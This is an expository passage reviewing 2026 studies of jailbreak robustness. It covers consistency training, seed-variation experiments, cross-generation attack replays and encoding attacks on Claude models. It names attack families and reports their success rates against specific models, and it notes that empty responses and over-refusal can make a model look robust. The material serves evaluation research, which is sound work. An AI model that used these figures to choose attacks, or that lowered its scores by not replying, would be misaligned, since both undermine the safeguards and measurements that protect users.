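Developers can also train on the same examples in different ways, and two 2026 studies of consistency training show how much this changes the result. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one. WildJailbreak applies a similar idea by pairing disguised prompts with the refusals to their plain versions.

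In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two methods on five open-weight reasoning models. They trained each model on about 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a disguised version from one LLM-based attack family, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. Output-level training teaches the model to answer the disguised prompt with the full answer the original model gave to the plain one. Activation-level training instead adjusts the model so that its internal activations just before it begins to respond to the disguised prompt match those for the plain one.

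The researchers tested the models on about 100 other HarmBench requests. In the static test, each model received prewritten prompts from the family used in training. In the adaptive test, a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to attack the specific model being tested, had 40 attempts at each request. The attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Model | Static: untrained | Static: output-level | Static: activation-level | Adaptive: untrained | Adaptive: output-level | Adaptive: activation-level |
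|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15.3% | 0% |

A low success rate for static attacks combined with a high one for adaptive attacks is weak evidence that a model was trained on a fixed set of attacks. Output-level training did leave that gap in Gemma and, more weakly, in Phi-4. But activation-level training on the same pairs left almost no gap in Phi-4, so a model without the gap may still have been trained on those attacks. The gap can also appear before any consistency training, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B, which had by far the largest in the table (12.2% against 94%). It arose there because an attacker with 40 well-aimed attempts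 is much more likely to succeed than a single ready-made prompt.

After output-level training, Qwen3-1.7B's results were 51% on the static test and 36% on the adaptive one, the reverse of the expected order. This may be noise, since the margins of error overlap slightly, or the attacker model may have failed to learn a good strategy. The adaptive attacker started from the same family of examples used in the training pairs, so even the adaptive test didn't measure resistance to a wholly unfamiliar disguise.

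The test that separated the two methods most clearly requires more than black-box access. Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that agreed to the harmful request, then let the model write its answer. After activation-level training, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output-level training complied. Both methods used the same pairs, so this difference reveals the training method but not the training examples.

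*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared output-level training with a newer method that trains the model on its own answers. In the newer method, the model responds to a disguised prompt, and a frozen copy that is given only the plain request scores each token of the response. Static attacks had similar success rates under both methods across three models, at 0%, 4.1% and 0% for output-level training and 0%, 0% and 1.1% for the newer method. Adaptive attacks succeeded 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of the time against output-level training, but 0%, 1.2% and 0% of the time against the newer method. An evaluator who ran only the static test would have concluded that the models were equally well protected.

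After output-level training, the third of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, resisted every attack of both kinds but had lost most of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 90.6% to 6.8% on a mathematics test. With the newer method, it scored 57.6% and 88.4%. Both versions learned from the same pairs and had almost identical attack success rates.

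The two studies also report quite different results from similar experiments. Both applied output-level training to Qwen3-8B with about 100 pairs from the same attack family and gave an adaptive attacker 40 attempts. Shah and colleagues report an attack success rate of 30%, while Han and colleagues report 12%. Han and colleagues counted only more clearly harmful answers as successes, and their training settings may have differed too. An outsider who compared two models using published figures like these could mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in training data.

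### Which marks point to exposure

After fine-tuning on HarmBench, models resisted a template attack almost completely but remained vulnerable to a multi-round attack. This pattern can't distinguish models exposed to HarmBench from others, because Xu and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in a Llama model that they class as older than HarmBench and did not fine-tune. On the new requests, the template attack succeeded against that model 2% of the time and the multi-round attack 78%.

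Widespread refusal of harmless requests and a sharp loss of ability are better evidence that someone trained a model heavily on a narrow set of examples. They don't show what the examples were, and a developer would normally notice such damage and fix it before release.

The most specific sign that a model was trained on suspected material is a difference between its behavior on that material and on new material that closely matches it. General caution, weak comprehension and broad safety training should affect behavior on both about equally, whereas memorizing or overfitting particular prompts should affect it unequally. Peng and colleagues found a large difference between a classifier's performance on the attacks it had learned from and on altered versions of them, although some of the alterations also made the attacks harder to recognize. In the HarmBench experiment, the extra drop on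 the training requests was only 1.8 points. With about 50 requests per attack, that would be too small to distinguish from chance even without the apparent copying error.

Finding a difference of this kind is therefore much more informative than not finding one. Suppose 30% of exposed models show a clear difference and only 5% of unexposed ones do. An evaluator who starts with a 0.4 probability that a model was exposed should raise it to 0.8 after finding the difference, but lower it only to about 0.33 after looking and not finding it.

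## Experiments that repeat a training run

Two models trained on exactly the same data can fail on different jailbreaks because training involves chance. Before attributing a difference in behavior to a difference in data, an evaluator needs to know how much models differ when the data is the same. Researchers can measure this by repeating a training run and changing only its random choices. Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues did so with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026.

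### How the study separates data from chance

The study starts from DataDecide, an open collection of base models that includes three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text and the choices about how to filter, deduplicate and mix it, and doesn't include the safety data. The three models for each recipe differ only in their pretraining seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data.

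Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training, based on Tülu 3 and its three safety collections. They post-trained each one twice, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildJailbreak's evaluation set supplied 2,000 of them, and the other 1,212 came from HarmBench and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 human-written templates. The researchers first removed test prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data. The WildGuard classifier then labeled each answer as a refusal or not, which gave a vulnerability profile for every model.

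To compare two profiles, the researchers computed their correlation, which is 1 when the two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this noise with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here *r* is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is how well it would agree with a fresh measurement of the same model. To estimate it, the researchers split the model's answers into two halves of ten and correlated the failure rates from the two halves. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability for all twenty answers is 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

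For example, models from the same pretraining run on one recipe had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is about 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984. The researchers also checked the formula by repeating the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, which should give nearly identical models. The correction raised the measured correlation for these repeats from 0.945 to 0.9999.

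### Which jailbreaks work depends mostly on the run

The table compares pairs of models by what they share in pretraining. All the models had the same safety data. A "reliable" jailbreak is a prompt that works on a model at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | Range across pairs | Chance that a reliable jailbreak for one is also reliable for the other |
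|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 | 58.7% |

Switching to another run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and switching the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

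Every pair from the same run correlated more closely than any pair from different runs, so a correlation of 0.97 would be very strong evidence of a shared run. A correlation of 0.82 would be weak evidence about whether two models had the same pretraining data, because the ranges for the same and different data overlap widely. Data that is unusual enough can still have a visible effect. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, and its models correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes.

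Even 0.811 overstates how much two runs agree, because almost all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with requests in the strongest templates. On the HarmBench prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of each template and each request and subtracted both, leaving each model's response to particular combinations of the two. The correlation was then 0.946 between models from the same run, 0.421 between different runs on the same data, and 0.365 between runs on different data.

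The researchers also pretrained one base model two more times with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were identical. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which can change the rounding. In a short test, runs with the same seed already had slightly different weights after one training step. By the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The profiles of models from the same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. So even someone who knew all the training data and its exact order couldn't predict precisely which jailbreaks would succeed.

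One internal number per prompt accounted for about half of the difference between runs. In each model, the researchers found a "refusal direction" by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The further a prompt moved the activations along this direction, the less often the model complied. The researchers then edited one model so that each prompt's position along the direction matched the one measured in a model from another run, adjusted for scale. On average over twelve pairs, this closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. Assigning these positions to the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar than before. Different runs seem to learn a similar mechanism for refusing but differ in which prompts trigger it. The edit requires access to the weights, so an outsider can't use it to separate the effect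 of the run from that of the data.

### Comparing attack templates

Evaluators often look at which attack works best on a model. The most successful of the 91 HarmBench templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so a narrow lead could easily be noise, but that can't explain the difference between the two kinds of pair, because both were tested on the same prompts.

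Larger leads also reversed between training runs. When one template succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on one model, the order was reversed only 2.2% of the time on a second model from the same run, 25.3% of the time on a model from another run with the same pretraining data, and 26.6% of the time on a model with different pretraining data. A reversal is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely between runs with different data as between runs with the same data, so it is almost worthless as evidence that the data differed.

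In this study, models trained on the same safety examples often differed in which of two templates they resisted better. So if one model resists role-play better than encoded text and another model does the reverse, that may not mean their developers trained on different attacks. A single template is much narrower than an attack family, however, and averaging over many templates should remove some of the noise. Across all 91 templates, the rankings from different runs on the same data still correlated at 0.741. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other.

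### How often a model fails

The pretraining data matters more for a model's average failure rate than for its pattern of failures. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in that average among the three things they had changed:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

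The intervals are too wide to establish that the data matters more than the run. The result also depends on the judge. When Qwen3Guard, another classifier, judged the answers, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%.

A single model is also a poor guide to its recipe. Its average failure rate typically differed by 3.44 percentage points from the average for many models trained on the same recipe, and the recipes' averages varied by about as much (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). When two recipes were compared using one model each, they came out in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Training three base models per recipe, with one post-training seed each, would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

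These figures roughly indicate how large a gap between two models must be before it is unlikely to be chance. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the difference between two models from separate runs has a standard deviation of 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. A gap of nearly 10 points or more would then appear in about one in twenty pairs, even with the same pretraining and safety data. The threshold may differ for other models and tests, but evaluators usually lack the repeated runs needed to estimate it.

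### Identifying a model's ancestry

Chance variation between runs makes it harder to infer the training data but easier to recognize which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues used one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most closely correlated profile. With nearly the full prompt set, all 75 matches were correct. With 50 random prompts, 98% were correct on average, compared with about 1% for guessing.

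Matching a model to its data recipe was much harder. For each recipe, the researchers averaged the profiles of four models from two runs, then tried to match the two models from the third run to these averages. They identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models, or 48%, compared with 4% for guessing, so the profiles carry some information about pretraining data. Even this accuracy required reference models trained on every candidate recipe and more than 3,000 prompts.

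A profile is therefore better evidence that two models share a base model than that they share data. An auditor could use one, for instance, to check a company's denial that it built on another company's model. The auditor would need a model from the suspected run for comparison, and the 98% figure applies to models that had the same post-training.

### Replacing the safety data

Because the 25 recipes differ only in pretraining data, Chang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test how safety data affects a profile. Using the three base models from one recipe, they replaced the 110,800 safety examples in Tülu 3's SFT data with the same number from other public collections, including two from Nvidia and one from Anthropic. Each set contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. Everything else stayed the same, including the DPO stage, where about 4% of the preference pairs still used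 prompts that matched the removed examples.

| What the two models share | All jailbreak prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Pretraining run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Patterns of failures correlated at 0.558 between models from the same pretraining run with different safety data, and at 0.814 between models from different runs with the same safety data (Tülu 3's, in the first two rows). Replacing the safety data therefore changed these patterns more than repeating pretraining did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they limit their main conclusion to models with the same safety training.

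Almost all of the change in the profile occurred on the WildJailbreak prompts, which came from the same source as 49,965 of the removed training examples. On HarmBench prompts, models from the same run still agreed closely after the replacement. This is some of the best evidence that safety data affects behavior in ways that black-box access can reveal, and that the effect is concentrated on prompts resembling the training examples. However, the researchers split the results by source only after seeing the data, and they tested only one replacement.

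By the judge's count, attacks succeeded an average of 49% of the time on models trained with Tülu 3's safety data, which included WildJailbreak, and 25% of the time on models trained with the replacement. An evaluator who took resistance to these prompts as a sign of training on WildJailbreak would probably have picked the wrong group. The true gap may be smaller, because human labels confirmed 76% of the judge's reported failures in the replacement group but only 53% in the 25-recipe experiment. WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts may have caused the gap by teaching small models to comply with disguised requests in general, but the study did not test this.

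Models trained on the same safety data can still have different profiles. The Allen Institute's own OLMo 2 1B, after DPO, had been trained on the same safety examples as the 150 models, but its pretraining run was much longer. Its profile correlated with theirs at only 0.636 on average. To recognize a safety dataset from a profile, an evaluator would therefore need reference models that resemble the target in other ways, and nobody outside the company can build those for a large commercial model.

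The replacement also made it harder to identify the pretraining run. With nearly all the prompts, the researchers still matched all twelve models to the right run, but the margins were small. The average measured correlation was 0.530 with the right run and 0.501 with the closest wrong one. With 1,000 prompts, 87% of matches were correct, and with 50 prompts, only 14% were. An auditor comparing products from two companies, which would almost certainly have used different safety data, should expect results closer to these than to the 98%.

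### How far the results extend

All of these models are small. The main comparison gave similar results at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but the gap between same-run and different-run pairs did not change consistently with size. From 150 million to 1 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 0.204 to 0.171 when the judge counted refusals and grew from 0.064 to 0.165 when the judge counted harmful answers. Extending either trend to a commercial model hundreds of times larger would be guesswork. Repeating the experiment at larger sizes takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

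All the models also went through essentially the same post-training recipe, which didn't include reinforcement learning. Training much longer on safety, or on the model's own answers, might make different runs fail in more similar ways.

Another weakness is that the judge, WildGuard, often misclassified refusals as compliance. Correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Such errors could also inflate the correlation between models from the same run, because these models write similar answers and the judge may misclassify both in the same way. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge had labeled them. Models from the same run still agreed more, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.635 compared with 0.479 for different runs. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.036 to 0.294,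 excludes zero but leaves its size quite uncertain.

### Changing only the last pretraining data

A pretraining run can also affect refusals in a way that standard tests miss until later in training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a version of OLMo 2 1B partly trained on 49 billion tokens and made six branches from it. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Every branch then received the same SFT, which included refusals, and then the same DPO on general preference data.

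After SFT, the web and safety branches scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusals more in the web branch (16.9 points) than in the safety branch (6.1), although both learned the task equally well.

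The order of the data also mattered when Lu and colleagues trained on both safety text and filtered web text. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points if the safety text came last and 35.9 if it came first. Copying refusal phrases probably doesn't explain the protection, because a branch trained on discussions of AI values and rules had more explicit refusals in its data than the safety branch but didn't gain the same protection. The safety branch did not get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

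The three repetitions behind these averages varied only the stages after the 500 million tokens of extra pretraining. Some of the difference between branches could therefore be chance variation of the kind Chang and colleagues measured. The effect also appeared in a second model family, Pythia, where DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 points after safety text, although those branches started from different refusal rates. This result and the order experiment make it unlikely that chance explains the whole effect.

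An evaluator who compared only the finished web and safety branches might conclude that the safety branch had more refusals in its post-training data, even though both branches had the same post-training data. How often this happens with commercial models depends on how much safety text their developers add near the end of pretraining. The protection fell from 9.1 points when the extra text equaled about 1% of earlier pretraining to 3.0 points at 0.1%, and to about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. If the effect depends on this percentage, a developer that had pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 100 billion tokens of safety text to get the full 9.1 points.

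## Comparisons of released models across attack families and generations

Evaluators studying commercial models can't retrain them or change their safety data. Instead, they can run the same attacks on several released models and look for an attack that works on one but not another, or that no longer works on the newest version. Evaluators often attribute such differences to training. For example, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one attack on ten OpenAI models, found that every "pro" version resisted it, and credited extra safety training. This assumes that models differ in resistance because their safety training differs, but a pro version might resist the attack simply because it reasons longer before answering, with no additional safety data.

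### Thirteen attacks on ten models

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the 13 attacks from their fine-tuning experiment on ten models, again using HarmBench requests. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models.

| Attack (family) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-235B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (logprob) | 96.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
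| ReNeLLM (strategy) | 82.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| PAP (strategy) | 75.0% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| CodeAttacker (strategy) | 58.0% | 69.5% | 80.0% | 33.0% | 40.0% |
| DrAttack (strategy) | 37.0% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GPTFuzzer (template) | 87.5% | 15.5% | 56.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| ActorBreaker (multi-round) | 79.5% | 73.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 35.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (LLM) | 52.0% | 31.5% | 72.0% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
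| PAIR (LLM) | 51.0% | 47.5% | 80.0% | 16.5% | 14.0% |
| Flip (shuffle) | 49.0% | 51.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| BON (shuffle) | 20.0% | 26.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Multijail (flaw) | 35.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| CipherChat (flaw) | 14.0% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |

The average attack success rate fell from 56.6% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to 35.1% on the larger Qwen2.5-Max. The success rates of LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM dropped to zero, but CodeAttacker, DrAttack, Flip and BON were more effective against Qwen2.5-Max.

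Two attack success rates fell to zero for Qwen2.5-Max, while four rose. This pattern is good evidence against general caution as the explanation, since general caution would lower every rate. It is much weaker evidence that Alibaba trained the model on the two attacks that stopped working.

One problem is that success rates for attacks in the same family don't all change in the same direction. The average for the four strategy-based attacks fell from 63% to 45%, but without ReNeLLM it would have risen from 57% to 60%. The evaluator could therefore claim at most that Alibaba trained on ReNeLLM, not that its data covered strategy-based attacks in general. Another problem is that the same two attacks succeeded 95% and 81% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released a few months later. A company that had collected effective training examples would have had good reason to reuse them. The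 two attacks' success rates also rose from zero to 74% and 66% when Xu and colleagues used newly written requests.

Repeated measurements of the same model can also differ. In the paper's main comparison, Flip succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HarmBench 26.5% of the time, but in the later test of exposure, it succeeded 5.0% of the time on the same model and benchmark. CodeAttacker's success rate on Mistral-7B was 73% in the main comparison and 48% in the later test. If one model's rate can vary by more than 20 points within a paper, a gap of that size between two models may not be caused by differences in their training.

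Some attacks are better suited to this kind of inference than others. An attack that works equally well on every model can't reveal how their training differs. Xu and colleagues measure how unevenly an attack's success is spread with an index borrowed from economics:

CIPA = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

Here αᵢ is the attack's success rate on model *i*. With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and one that works equally well on six but always fails on the other four scores about 0.17. ActorBreaker, the multi-round attack, scores 0.11. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16 because it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four.

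Differences in training could explain such a clean split, but so could differences in how the models are served. The four resistant models (Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are the only closed models in the set apart from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. LLM-Adaptive follows token probabilities, which closed services often restrict, and such services may also filter prompts. Either the restrictions or the filtering could produce the split without any difference in safety data.

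A low average attack success rate doesn't show broad coverage either. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average and half of them never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

### Explanations for the newer models' robustness

Xu and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks better than older ones. The first is deliberative alignment, in which the developer trains a model to reason about its safety rules before answering. The second is extensive adversarial testing by outside experts, with repeated retraining on what the tests find. The third is several layers of safeguards.

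Their own summary of how each model was aligned gives little basis for choosing among these. It lists deliberative alignment only for o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly the same average attack success rate (23.2% and 23.6%), and the summary lists only more common methods for both, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It lists no method for GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-235B. The entry for Qwen2.5-Max is only "SFT, RL", which would fit almost any set of safety examples.

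The researchers infer from multi-round attacks that most alignment datasets consist mainly of short, single-turn exchanges. They assume that safety training protects mainly against the kinds of conversation it contains, and they found that ActorBreaker succeeded on 61% of attempts on average, including 53% against o1-mini. WildJailbreak, which has one prompt and one answer per example, fits this claim about datasets in general. However, the attacker had up to 20 turns to respond to what the model wrote, and even a model trained equally on short and long conversations would probably fail more often under those conditions.

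### Static and adaptive attacks across generations

Comparing successive models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on safety, security and privacy. Its jailbreak scores give the percentage of attacks a model resisted. Two of the three jailbreak tests are static. Cipher uses encoded requests, and Jailbroken uses the kinds of attack that Wei and colleagues studied in 2023. The third, PAIR, is adaptive, because a second language model rewrites each request in response to the target's answers.

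The published tables use short product names that don't identify the exact versions tested. "Grok 3" and "Grok 4" are xAI's Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast, "Claude-3.5" and "Claude-4.5" are Anthropic's small Haiku models, and "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini. The last column below is the average score on four tests of whether a model answers harmless requests.

| Older and newer model | Cipher | Jailbroken | PAIR | Harmless requests |
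|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini → Grok 4 Fast | 73.67 → 99.72 | 68.41 → 96.77 | 0 → 23 | 94.43 → 88.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.55 → 99.88 | 99.07 → 99.52 | 41 → 96 | 67.23 → 82.34 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 mini | 64.85 → 96.80 | 84.21 → 98.82 | 5 → 75 | 94.39 → 87.87 |

Grok 4 Fast resisted nearly every encoded request, but PAIR still succeeded against it 77% of the time. This suggests that xAI trained the newer model on encoded requests, or on a broad set of fixed jailbreaks, and did much less to protect it against attackers who revise their prompts. The inference about encodings is stronger because the newer model is probably more capable. More capable models usually read encoded text better, so without additional protection it should have become easier to attack this way, just as GPT-4 was easier to attack with encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

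The contrast with PAIR is weaker evidence, because GPT-OSS-20B had a similar gap before Shah and colleagues gave it consistency training. Deniz and colleagues also left the providers' content filters on, so a filter that detects encoded text could have produced some of the improvement on Cipher.

The Claude models show a different pattern, with the PAIR score rising from 41 to 96. Anthropic may have trained Haiku 4.5 against adaptive attackers, or it may have found a better way to train on fixed prompts. Training on fixed prompts can also protect a model from adaptive attacks, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

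The older Claude model resisted 99% of the Jailbroken attacks but only 72% of the encoded requests in Cipher, so its protection against one set of static attacks did not fully carry over to another. Its safety data may have covered the kinds of attack in Jailbroken better than those in Cipher, or Cipher's encoded requests may be harder to recognize as harmful.

Deniz and colleagues found that the average model's best and worst categories differed by 47.0 points within a jailbreak test and by 13.6 points when they tested models on unusual writing styles. They interpret this unevenness as a form of overfitting, in which models learn to refuse familiar kinds of risk without learning a more general principle. But some jailbreaks are stronger than others, which would produce a gap even in a model whose training covered them all equally. Overfitting would be a better explanation if different models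 had different weak categories, since a strong attack should be difficult for most models.

### Old attacks that stop working

When a jailbreak works on one generation of a model but fails on the next, this may suggest that the developer found it and trained against it. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) helps test this inference. The study used an evolutionary search to find successful attacks on one model from each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma family, then replayed each model's attacks on the other three.

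Attacks found on Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Attacks found on Gemma 2 and later generations also succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which Google could not have trained against them because it released Gemma 1 before those models existed. Most attacks were specific to the model on which the search found them, so an old attack's failure on a new model is weak evidence that anyone trained the new model to resist it.

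Resistance to attacks also does not improve with every generation. The search found successful attacks for 21.3% of its entries on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Mitra ran only three searches per model, too few to establish statistical significance, but all three on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Success rates on individual topics changed even more than the overall rates. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime requests, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation.

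An evaluator might plausibly infer from this that Google added a lot of safety data on cybercrime between the two generations, because a general improvement would probably have reduced both rates by more similar amounts. This doesn't show how attack families compare, however, because the study breaks down success by topic, not by disguise. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its earlier safety training, but lists a different data mixture, a changed post-training recipe and greater ability as alternatives. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training details that Google hasn't published.

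### Encoding attacks on recent Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) makes the clearest claim that safety training has dealt with a whole group of attacks. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

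| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion in a single prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision of one prompt (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Search through many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

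The PAIR figures come from incomplete runs that covered different topics for the two models, so they support only a rough comparison.

The static disguises included encodings, ciphers, split-up requests, role-play and imitation encyclopedia articles. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Franco infers that modern safety training "appears to have largely closed those well-documented holes". This inference holds only if the models could read the disguised requests and would have answered them without the relevant training.

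The first assumption is reasonable for models this capable, although the study did not report a control with harmless requests in the same disguises. The second is harder to defend, because refusal training can extend to disguises it never included. Filters outside the model could also have blocked some attempts. The study did not test an older Claude model, so it can show that these attacks rarely work now, but not when or why they stopped working. The Haiku models' Cipher scores partly make up for this, because they rose from 71.55 to 99.88 between two Anthropic models on a similar kind of attack.

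The result also doesn't hold for every fixed prompt. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) describes earlier research in which single prompts written in an unusual style still often succeeded.

The difference between static and adaptive attacks may be smaller here than the table suggests. In the search attack, more than half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps, when the attacker had received little or no feedback. The attacker's main advantage was probably that it could write a plausible reason for the request in ordinary language. Franco similarly describes the remaining weakness as "contextual, not lexical". If the results reveal a gap in Anthropic's safety data, it more likely concerns persuasive framing than adaptive attacks as such.

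### Refusing more and being harder to break

A model can get a low attack success rate by resisting attacks, or by often returning nothing, since an empty response can't be harmful. Across the persuasion and search attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76.4%, and Fable 5 on 56.1%.

The search attack drew harmful answers from Opus 4.8 in 8.52% of attempts and from Fable 5 in 5.02%. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.13% and 9.74%, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from not replying. An evaluator who inferred from the original rates that Fable 5 had special training against search attacks would probably have been wrong. The difference on persuasion remained when only replies were counted, with harmful answers in 3.07% of Opus 4.8's replies and 0.69% of Fable 5's, more than a fourfold difference. Different training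 on persuasive prompts could explain it.

The adjustment removes only empty responses and still counts written refusals as replies. The attempts that got a reply also differ between models. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the most blatant requests, its remaining attempts may have been harder to recognize as harmful than those Opus 4.8 replied to. An empty response may also come from a classifier outside the model, which is a real possibility for Fable 5 given the safeguards Anthropic describes.

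Evaluators should be careful when explaining changes between versions, as the results for Fable 5.1 show. Under the search attack, the failure rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, which Franco treats as evidence that targeted repair works. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1's overall failure rate was about 18 times Fable 5's. But the two rounds of testing used different attacker models. A better attacker could explain part of the rise but is less likely to explain the fall, so an improvement in child safety is more credible, although Franco had no evidence from Anthropic about what the company changed.

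Deniz and colleagues measured the tradeoff more directly by testing harmless requests. Across their models, the score for answering these requests correlated with jailbreak resistance at −0.39, so a linear relationship would explain only about 15% of the variation in resistance. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 mini resisted more attacks than their predecessors but also refused more harmless requests, so general caution may account for some of their progress. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted many more attacks than its predecessor, while its average score on harmless requests rose from 67 to 82.

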